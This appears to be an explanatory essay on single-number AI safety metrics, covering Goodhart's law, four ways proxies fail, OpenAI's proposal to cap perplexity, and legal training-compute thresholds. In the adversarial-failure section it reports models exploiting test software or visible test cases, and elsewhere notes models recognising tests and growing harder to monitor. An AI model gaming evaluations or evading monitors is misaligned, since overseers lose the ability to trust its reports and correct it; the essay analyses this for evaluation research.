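# Single-number safety metrics at AI developers and how they are chosen, kept and dropped

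## What a headline safety metric is and how it goes wrong

A headline safety metric is a single number that a company or regulator uses to state, compare or limit the risk from an AI system. Examples include the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses and the amount of computation used to train it.

Almost every such number is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people cannot measure directly. Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will help someone break into a hospital's computers next year, but a developer can measure the model's refusal rate in an afternoon. The proxy is useful as long as it *tracks* the risk, meaning that when the number changes, the risk changes too. Developers and lawmakers often add a *limit*, a value of the metric that triggers a duty such as a further test, a safeguard or a pause. If a model can be sold at a score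 of 75 but not at 74, its developers have a commercial reason to want the higher score, apart from any concern for safety.

The metrics in use measure different things. Some measure capability, meaning what a model can do. Examples are its score on a set of hacking tasks and its log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability it gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text it has not seen. Others, such as the refusal rate, measure behaviour, meaning what the model does in tests. A count of real break-ins that people carried out with the model's help would measure harm. Inferring one of these from another can go wrong. A model may be able to write an attack program but refuse whenever a tester asks for one. It may also refuse the tester but comply when a user words the request differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that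 even a model its developer never releases can cause harm, so a count of customers' misuse would miss some of it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators report capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's openness about its own governance as separate layers of evidence, and that nobody combine them into one safety score. This is sensible, but developers who follow the advice give up having a single score, which is what makes a headline metric attractive.

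Several groups have reasons to want a single safety number. A company whose rival advertises a safer model needs something to set beside the rival's claim, and a single figure is more persuasive than a page of results with caveats. A regulator needs a threshold that applies to every company alike. After a public incident, legislators and journalists want to see improvement soon, and a score that has risen from 70 to 81 looks like improvement. A number can also give outsiders a way to check a company's promises. Brundage and colleagues argue that users, investors, insurers and policymakers need ways to verify that promised safeguards exist, and that outsiders are right to doubt firms "checking their own homework". An outsider who can run the test can check a promise to release nothing that scores below 75, but not a promise to release a model only when the company judges it safe. Brundage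 and colleagues themselves propose independent auditors who see confidential material, choose their own metrics and guard them against *gaming*, which means raising the score without improving what it stands for.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in the economy, and each bank chose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the sake of control. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's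 law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original statistical regularity is genuine but depends heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A refusal rate, for example, might be a good guide to safety among models that have not been trained to raise it.

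The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view by studying social programmes, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He may well have been first, since he gave a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974. He wrote that the more people use an indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws, and one of his cases illustrates both. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. This distorted both the statistic and the sentencing. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors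 according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on that test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was the score. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

The version of Goodhart's law most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), who was writing about the inspection of British universities. McIntyre (2000) credits her with a shorter, more general restatement of Goodhart that follows earlier work by Keith Hoskin.

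Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's remark is about a relation between two quantities, which can collapse without anybody cheating. Campbell is talking about people with something to gain. He claims that the more a measure is used, the more it is corrupted, and he adds a harm that the other two leave out, which is damage to the activity itself. Strathern's sentence omits both Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's point that corruption grows with use. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a measure can become a target and still be fairly good, as the simplest kind of failure shows.

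### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts metric failures by mechanism. It considers someone who cannot see the goal, *G*, and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on a metric, *M*. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting on *M* in this way makes its statistical relation to *G* collapse.

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models and will release one. Each model's true safety is the percentage of dangerous requests it would handle safely in real use. Across such models, true safety averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. Nobody can observe true safety, so the developer measures the percentage of 85 test prompts that each model handles safely. Because the test is so short, its random error is also about 5 percentage points.

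**Regressional failure.** The developer picks the top scorer. With these figures, the best of ten models will score about 81 on average, and its true safety will average about 75. True differences and random errors are equally large here, so only half of the winner's 11-point lead over the average candidate reflects greater safety. Searching harder widens the gap between score and true safety: the best of a hundred such models would score about 88 and have a true safety of about 79. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable, because selecting on an inexact metric always means selecting partly for its errors. It is also mild, because the winner is still safer than the average candidate, and anyone who knows the size of the error can estimate the winner's true safety by halving its lead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as seemingly the easiest form to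 beat, using Bayes' rule, the standard method for making that correction.

The harm from selecting on a metric, however, depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, metric equals goal plus discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the law holds only weakly. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, then a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the very top scores. The developer could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a fault in the grading software adds 25 points to one model in ten. That model will nearly always be chosen, with a score of about 95, but its true safety will average about 70, no better than that of a model picked at random.

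Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from such results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on how hard developers optimise it. Their premise about the breaking point is persuasive. Their further claim, that the severe form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, is harder to apply to published scores, because a percentage can be wrong by at most a hundred points, while errors that follow a power law have no upper limit.

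**Extremal failure.** Now the developer keeps training variants until one scores 98. Among the original ten, which scored from about 60 to 80, each extra point of score went with half a point of true safety, so the corrected estimate for the new model is 84. Its true safety is 66. It reached 98 by declining every request that contains one of the alarming words common in the test, but real users often ask in plain words. The correction that worked for the lucky winner fails here because the relation behind it held only in the range the developer had observed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The developer may have fitted too simple a rule to too narrow a range, or the world may behave differently beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than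 the lucky-winner failure, since the change comes suddenly as optimisation increases.

**Causal failure** can occur when the developer changes a model instead of only selecting one. Suppose careful models tend to attach warnings to their answers, and the grader has come to give credit for warnings. The developer therefore makes the model that scored 81 add a standard warning to every answer. Its score rises to 89, but its true safety stays at 75, because adding warnings doesn't make a model more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same failure in the training of language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a scoring model that has learned to favor length will also reward longer answers that are no better. The crudest example of causal failure is a teacher who changes the grades. In a subtler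 one, the teacher drills exam technique, which raises the marks on two different tests and weakens the relation between them.

**Adversarial failure** occurs when someone with aims of their own distorts the metric. Suppose one of the developer's teams, whose bonus depends on the score, has a model with a true safety of 66. The team trains it on the 85 test prompts and it scores 97. Much the same thing happened in Texarkana. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases in which the incentive itself creates the problem, as a bonus does, from cases in which an agent with its own purposes exploits a metric that it knows others will use. That agent could be the model. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. That reason no longer holds. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation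 that evaluates AI models, on leading models that exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the task, though they caution that such examples do not show how common the behaviour is.

It matters which of these has happened, since the remedies differ. Suppose the developer writes 85 fresh prompts of the same kind and tests all four models again. On average it would find this:

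| Model | Published score | Score on fresh prompts | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky winner among ten (regressional) | 81 | 75 | 75 |
| Reacts to alarming words (extremal) | 98 | 98 | 66 |
| Adds a warning to everything (causal) | 89 | 83 | 75 |
| Trained on the test prompts (adversarial) | 97 | 66 | 66 |

Testing with new prompts exposes the luck and the cheating. It doesn't catch the model that reacts to alarming words, because the new prompts contain the same words, and it doesn't remove the eight unearned points from the warning. In real cases, the mechanisms in the table often occur together. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four types as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". A suspicious score doesn't show what caused it, so anyone who attributes it to one of the types needs separate evidence that this mechanism was at work.

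### What becomes of the number

A developer that learns of such a flaw can keep the metric as it is, repair it by changing how it measures the quantity or where it sets the limit, replace it with another metric, or drop it without a replacement. A replacement can also distort behavior. Campbell recalls that Soviet factories produced their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, when planners set targets by weight, and the smallest nails when planners counted pieces.

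Developers drop a metric either because it no longer tracks the risk and decisions based on it are going wrong, or because its limit now keeps them from a release, a contract or a lead over a rival. Officials prefer to give the first reason. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said of the bank's abandoned money-supply targets, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

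Both reasons can be true at once, which makes such cases hard to judge. Suppose a developer has promised to release nothing that scores below 75. A rival releases a new product, the developer's own next model scores 73, and in the same month an engineer discovers that one of the teams has been training on the test prompts. The company withdraws the promise and cites the discovery, which is real, but it is also under commercial pressure. Training on the prompts inflates scores, so if the new model was trained on them too, 73 overstates its safety. The flaw is therefore a reason to adopt a new test or a higher limit, not to drop the limit altogether. It would also help to know whether the company had heard of the problem a year earlier, when its models were passing. A limit that is very expensive to meet and adds little safety may deserve to go, but a company that drops it for that reason should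 have to defend the decision openly.

A metric that a developer keeps needs the same scrutiny as one it drops. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. A developer likewise has an incentive to keep a flawed metric while its score is rising.

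## Choosing the metric, as OpenAI did with perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common gauge of progress. He also wanted them to agree on limits for perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. As a first step, he released OpenAI's own scores from GPT-3.5 onward. AI companies normally keep such data secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

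A later OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, makes the proposal part of a wider policy with two principles. The first would limit how smart AI systems become relative to people, even if developers align them perfectly with human aims. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and the most promising basis for such thresholds when used alongside other evaluations, but neither post sets a first limit.

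### Why OpenAI wanted a shared number

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the whole industry to use one measure. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. A shared measure would prevent this if every company stopped at the same measured point and could see where the others were.

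Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had already talked about slowing down, calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected Pachocki's proposal with the White House Accords and wrote that labs had agreed in them to establish safety standards and best practices. He called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

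Pachocki was worried about speed. For more than a year OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics, and after it switched to a new model, the solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in research on how to train AI models, perhaps as soon as 2027. AI would help with safety research too, but he expects that research to move too slowly to keep up.

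These are reasons to want some shared number, but they don't yet favour perplexity over other candidates. Part of its appeal was that OpenAI's researchers had already tracked it for years, and Pachocki chose to publish the version they rely on most.

### What log-perplexity measures

To calculate log-perplexity, an evaluator needs only the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

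log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the third makes up about three-quarters of their sum. Their average is 1.03, so the perplexity is e^1.03, or 2.8. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

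Converting one figure into the other depends on the base of the logarithm. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* gives perplexity as a power of 2, which is correct for base-2 logarithms. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms, as in the formula above. With natural logarithms, the published values convert as follows.

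| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The typical probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A model that assigned this probability to every token would get the same score. The steps are small. The fall from the mathematics model to the window is 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

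### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki does not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A model's abilities come mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data.
2. As OpenAI's models got better at prediction, new abilities appeared that nobody had clearly foreseen.
3. Tests of particular skills go out of date, because models soon reach the top of the scale, while prediction scores stay informative.
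4. Further progress will probably bring more new abilities, and the present ways of checking models will get worse.
5. Developers should therefore agree on limits that refer to perplexity and other measurements, and should not cross them until monitoring has reached a concrete milestone.

This argument uses perplexity as a measure of capability. Pachocki claims that a model with a log-perplexity of 0.75 can probably do more than one with 0.80, including things its developers have not thought to test, and that they should have better ways of monitoring it in place before they build it. The argument does not imply that the model with 0.80 is more honest or better behaved.

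### Does better prediction mean more ability?

In Pachocki's simplified account, developers first build a large computer and use it to *pretrain* a base model, which learns to predict a huge, unsorted collection of data. They then bring out what the base model can do through prompting and post-training. Post-training consists of further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Raschka similarly says that post-training lets a model get at the knowledge it acquired in pretraining. He also says that log-perplexity still correlates remarkably well with how good models seem in real use, but this is his impression and he gives no measurements.

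But developers have become much better at the second stage, as Pachocki admits in one of four caveats to his proposal. Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering makes a model drastically more capable but does not lower its perplexity.

An official who tracked only log-perplexity from 2023 to late 2025 would have thought OpenAI was making very little progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own chart, although almost three years separate them. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score similarly. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5.

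This weakens the first premise considerably. Pretraining may well be necessary for everything that follows, but the same base model can support very different levels of ability, depending on what its developer does next. A developer that had reached an agreed limit on perplexity could keep improving its products through post-training alone. Pachocki doesn't specify the "other measurements" in his proposal, which would have to detect this.

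Prediction also differs from ability for a reason unrelated to post-training. A model's perplexity improves when it puts high probability on what actually comes next and worsens sharply when it is confident and wrong, so a model can be right more often and still score worse. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a new model that is more confident than an old one will get a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose two models each choose between two possible tokens a hundred times. One is right 95 times and always gives its choice a probability of 99.9 percent. The other is right 90 times and always gives its choice 90 percent. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.35 and the second 0.33, so the less accurate model gets the better score.

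The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, there must be texts on which a model has very low perplexity but which it predicts wrongly. Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so it can hide a single error. If a model predicts 999 tokens of a program almost perfectly and gives the correct thousandth token a probability of only 1 percent, that mistake adds less than 0.005 to the score but may stop the program from working. Pachocki concedes in another of his caveats that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. His defense of the metric depends largely on his claim that large improvements in perplexity lead to entirely new abilities.

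### Did new abilities arrive as the score fell?

Pachocki's evidence is historical. GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. Both scored well for their time, on older test data. On the current data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could converse fluently, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use written reasoning productively. Once scores fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, with the breakthrough in mathematics at about 0.76.

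Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the correlation is due to the fact that "everything is always improving over time". Almost everything else about these models was changing at the same time, so the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 may also have had better post-training than its predecessor, or more time to think about each problem. To separate these effects, OpenAI could take several base models with different log-perplexities, give them all the same post-training, and test them on the same problems. If success in mathematics still jumped near 0.76, the case for perplexity would be much stronger.

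It's also unclear how anyone could have used the score in advance, since, as Pachocki stresses, nobody knew which abilities would appear at which values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki sees this as a reason for caution, because the next abilities may be equally surprising. He expects them to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but says that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

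This is a reasonable warning, but it is hard to disprove as a prediction because almost any impressive new result from a model in that range would fit it. The range comes from extrapolating recent progress at one company, so 0.70 is not a known danger point. The record shows at most that OpenAI's base models with markedly lower scores have usually been more capable, and that much of the increase in ability between 2023 and 2025 happened without lower scores.

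### Will the score stay informative?

Pachocki argues that ordinary tests, or benchmarks, don't stay useful for long. The benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Most modern benchmarks would be useless for GPT-2 because it would fail nearly everything. A prediction score, by contrast, can in principle place all of these models on one scale.

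In practice the scale has not stayed the same. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and begin with GPT-3.5. Pachocki notes that the ability to predict code would be a poor guide to the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on, and he suggests comparing them with modern models on general text instead. So a prediction score can also go out of date when developers change what they train their models on and what they want them to do. Code is a sensible choice in 2026, but how well a model predicts it might be a poor guide to other abilities, such as persuasion.

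A prediction score also can't keep falling forever. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, so even a perfect model would score above zero. Nobody knows where this floor is. Pachocki lists this as another caveat, and adds that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

It is hard to choose a limit without knowing the floor, the level of error that no model can avoid. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, to take a hypothetical figure, a model at 0.76 would have 0.16 of avoidable error left, and a fall to 0.70 would remove more than a third of it. If the floor were 0.30, the same fall would remove only about an eighth. A limit of 0.70 would be much closer to the best possible score with the higher floor, and each further drop of 0.01 would remove a larger share of the remaining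 avoidable error. The published figures don't show which floor is closer to the truth.

Pachocki also has a good argument here, one that applies to few other safety metrics. Research teams at AI companies have spent years trying to lower perplexity, and by his account this has kept producing more intelligent models. Perplexity has apparently remained a useful measure even as a target. On a strict reading of Strathern's sentence about measures that become targets, this should not have happened.

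### From a measure to a limit

A limit would reverse that pressure. Until now, a developer's researchers have wanted a low score because it meant a better model. If developers agreed not to go below, say, 0.70, a company would still want the better model, but it would prefer a score that made the model look worse than it was. The years of optimisation that Pachocki cites don't show that perplexity would withstand this, since nobody has yet had a reason to make it look high.

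A developer could keep the score from reflecting its model's ability in several ways. It could leave most computer code out of the pretraining data and teach coding afterwards, so that the base model does badly on a test made of code. It could spend its money on post-training, which the score does not measure. It could also change how the model divides text into tokens, which changes the score but not the model's ability. Unlike the police departments in Campbell's example, which had to persuade burglars to confess to extra crimes, a developer would only have to make technical choices that it could defend on other grounds.

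The milestones developers must reach before crossing a limit are even less settled than the limit itself. Pachocki gives one example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to degrade further, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested or trained. OpenAI's later post similarly says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern *monitorability*, meaning how well people or other systems can detect what a model is doing. But OpenAI gives no measure of monitorability there, and it warns that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence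 Metric* (2026) relays a complaint from Reuters that the original proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, and who would verify it.

Some critics would drop perplexity from the scheme. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, welcomes the publication of real figures and agrees that developers should have to demonstrate control before they train larger models. But he objects to using perplexity as the measure because it "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a code that gives a program access to an outside service). He would rather test whether models complete tasks, whether they stay within their permissions, and how safely they behave in isolated environments.

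O'Shei is right about what perplexity leaves out, but his objection is stronger against a safety score than against Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki wants a signal for when developers should look harder, which does not require predicting what a particular agent will do. O'Shei's alternative also depends on behaviour in tests, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable as models learn to recognise tests. A base model's prediction score is probably less affected by that problem. The more damaging criticism is that the signal must trigger at the right time, and with GPT-5.2 it would hardly have triggered at all.

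The phrase "model IQ" makes the proposal sound stronger than it is. OpenAI's first principle concerns how smart AI becomes *relative to people*, so applying it requires a measure on which people have meaningful scores. Log-perplexity on a company's code, where the model scored 0.76, is not such a measure, because nobody would judge a programmer's intelligence by the probabilities she assigned to each successive token in someone else's program.

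### Comparing one company's score with another's

An industry-wide limit must mean the same thing for every company, but a per-token score depends on how each model splits text into tokens. One model may treat a common word in a program as a single token, while another splits it into three. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so these differences affect the result. Lambert notes that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity.

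In an invented example, two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code (a byte is roughly one typed character). Model A divides the code into 250 tokens and Model B into 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 2.59 |
| Total for the whole text | 200 nats | 190 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.274 |

Model B is the better predictor, even though Model A has a clearly better log-perplexity, which is the average error per token. Over the whole text, Model B's total error is 190 nats (the unit that results from using natural logarithms), against 200 for Model A. Model B's average is worse because it divides the text into fewer tokens, and each one covers more text and is harder to predict. A limit that stopped models with a log-perplexity below 0.85 would therefore stop Model A and let Model B through.

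The remedy is to divide the total by something that does not depend on the model. *Bits per byte* does this. One multiplies the log-perplexity by the number of tokens, divides by the number of bytes, and divides again by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to turn nats into bits:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × tokens) / (bytes × ln 2)

This is also why Pachocki calls a language model a compressor. With a suitable coding method, someone could store the 1,000 bytes in about 34 bytes using Model B, or about 36 using Model A.

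The same difficulty may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced, for example, 5 percent fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4's 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 when measured in the new tokens. GPT-4 would then have been a weaker predictor than it appears, and the change of units would account for part of the strangely small gap between it and GPT-5.2, though this would not be enough by itself to support the first premise.

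The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve, including its steep fall in 2026, may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, noting that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Because the test uses the same text for every model, an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the scores together and have little effect on comparisons. It would be worse if newer models had trained on material resembling the test code, because they could then predict that code better without having improved as much in general. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

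Outsiders can't settle the question and have to take the scores on trust, because the test consists of OpenAI's private code. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the code private, since other companies' models would soon train on it if it were published, and it would stop being a fair test. The test may also favor some companies' models, because a model that has learned from earlier OpenAI code would have an advantage over an equally capable one that has never seen any. Bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer but not this advantage. Pachocki accepts that different test sets and training data make comparison difficult, and hopes that companies committed to transparency will find solutions. For example, an independent auditor could hold a varied collection of unpublished text and run every company's base models on it.

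### How others replied

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded with a score for Microsoft's own base model, MAI-2 Base. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested the model on OpenAI's code and obtained a log-perplexity of 0.819 (a perplexity of 2.27), close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman acknowledged that this was a special case. Other companies don't have access to OpenAI's test set, and he suggested that comparisons across the industry might need bits per byte and different evaluation data. The exchange shows that two companies can compare base models if they cooperate closely, but it was not an independent check because each company reported on its own model.

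People at METR were broadly favourable. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was less sure that it was the right metric for pacing development but thought it much better than training compute, because much recent progress seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Perplexity has a real advantage here, because if a company trains an equally good base model with half the computation, its compute figure halves but its log-perplexity stays the same. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's scores plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger computers and how much from better methods.

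Most of this praise is for publishing the scores, which is a much smaller step than agreeing to a limit. Mowshowitz makes a sensible case for starting there. He wants every leading developer, including Anthropic and Google, to release its figures, and he thinks it is acceptable at first if they can't be compared across companies. How much each company's new models differ from its old ones matters most at first. For that comparison, a company could use its own tokenizer and test set, as long as it kept them fixed.

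Anthropic is the most important company in this discussion after OpenAI, since its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, it has stated a preference for capability evaluations but has not named a specific metric to replace perplexity. Its preference is defensible because capability evaluations can measure gains from post-training that perplexity misses, and they test tasks that people have reason to worry about. However, they saturate and cover only the abilities that someone has thought of.

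The law may be keeping Anthropic from a fuller answer. It had recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz writes that until 14 December it was in a quiet period, when a company must be careful about what it says publicly. If it now released figures that were not in its prospectus, investors could ask why it had left them out and challenge every choice that went into them. This is Mowshowitz's explanation, not one Anthropic has given. He also notes that, according to the prospectus, Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

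Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that Anthropic has already shown METR equivalent scores in the unpublished parts of a report, though he says he has no inside information. He argues that Anthropic should release them whether or not it considers perplexity a good basis for limits. He seems right, allowing for the legal difficulty. OpenAI's decision to publish is evidence that the commercial damage is bearable, and a second company's figures would help show whether the pattern Pachocki describes exists outside OpenAI.

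### Criteria for choosing a metric

The dispute over perplexity brings out five properties that make a number attractive as a headline metric, and some of them conflict.

The metric should be easy to measure. An evaluator can compute log-perplexity by running a model over a fixed text, without human graders or elaborate test environments, and can repeat the measurement while a base model is still in training. A limit on development needs such a metric because a test that works only on the finished model comes too late to limit how it is developed.

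The metric should be **continuous**, so that people can see when a model is approaching a limit. One version of a model may fail a difficult hacking task a hundred times, and the next version may succeed. Log-perplexity, by contrast, changes by hundredths, so Pachocki can point to a range that OpenAI's models have not yet reached and ask developers to prepare for it.

The metric should be hard to saturate. Perplexity is harder to saturate than most benchmarks, but the tradeoff is that its meaning is vague. A test of whether a model can break into a particular kind of network will saturate sooner, but until then its result is much easier to interpret.

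Scores should be comparable between companies and over time, which for prediction means measuring bits per byte on the same text. Someone other than the company reporting the scores should also be able to check them. Publishing the test material would make checking easier but would let companies train models on it, so these requirements suggest having a trusted outsider keep the material secret and run the tests.

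A metric can have all five properties and still be nearly worthless as a measure of safety. A model's file size takes little effort to measure, varies continuously, never saturates, and is easy for an inspector to compare and check, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do and a worse one to how dangerous it is. Developers therefore need separate evidence that a metric tracks the risk. For perplexity, they could begin to supply it by publishing bits per byte for a series of base models alongside the results of dangerous-capability tests on the same models, before and after post-training. This would show how much warning a fall in the score gives.

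## Setting a limit, as laws and developers did with training compute

OpenAI proposed limits on perplexity without specifying their values. Lawmakers had been setting limits on *training compute* since 2023. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's limit is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26.

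*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for AI training. One A100 can perform at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need about 10,000 of them running at full speed for a year to reach 10^26. The paper estimates that renting newer chips would cost about $70 million for a run of that size and about $7 million for one of 10^25 operations. These cost estimates assume a low rental price and leave out staff and earlier experiments.

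### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators want to identify a dangerous model before it is built, and a developer can estimate training compute from its plans. Capability tests require a finished model, and user counts require a released one. For a standard language model, the usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European limit. Developers already make this calculation because they have to pay for the chips.

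Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they actually reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap between them would prompt questions. Companies that rent out chips can also see how much computing a customer buys without seeing the customer's data or code. Erben and colleagues are less hopeful about detecting undeclared training runs, which would probably require new legal powers or international agreements.

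Compute is also hard to game. A developer can fail a benchmark on purpose and still have an excellent model, but training with fewer operations to stay under a limit, using the same methods, produces a weaker one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), however, attributes the metric's popularity in law mainly to its being an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

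Training compute is linked to risk only indirectly. Larger training runs have generally produced lower log-perplexity, as Erben and colleagues illustrate with data on 231 language models. Lower log-perplexity tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because each of these three relations is loose. If each correlation were 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

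### Four limits and what they trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its limit at 10^26 operations. Companies developing models above that limit had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it), and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

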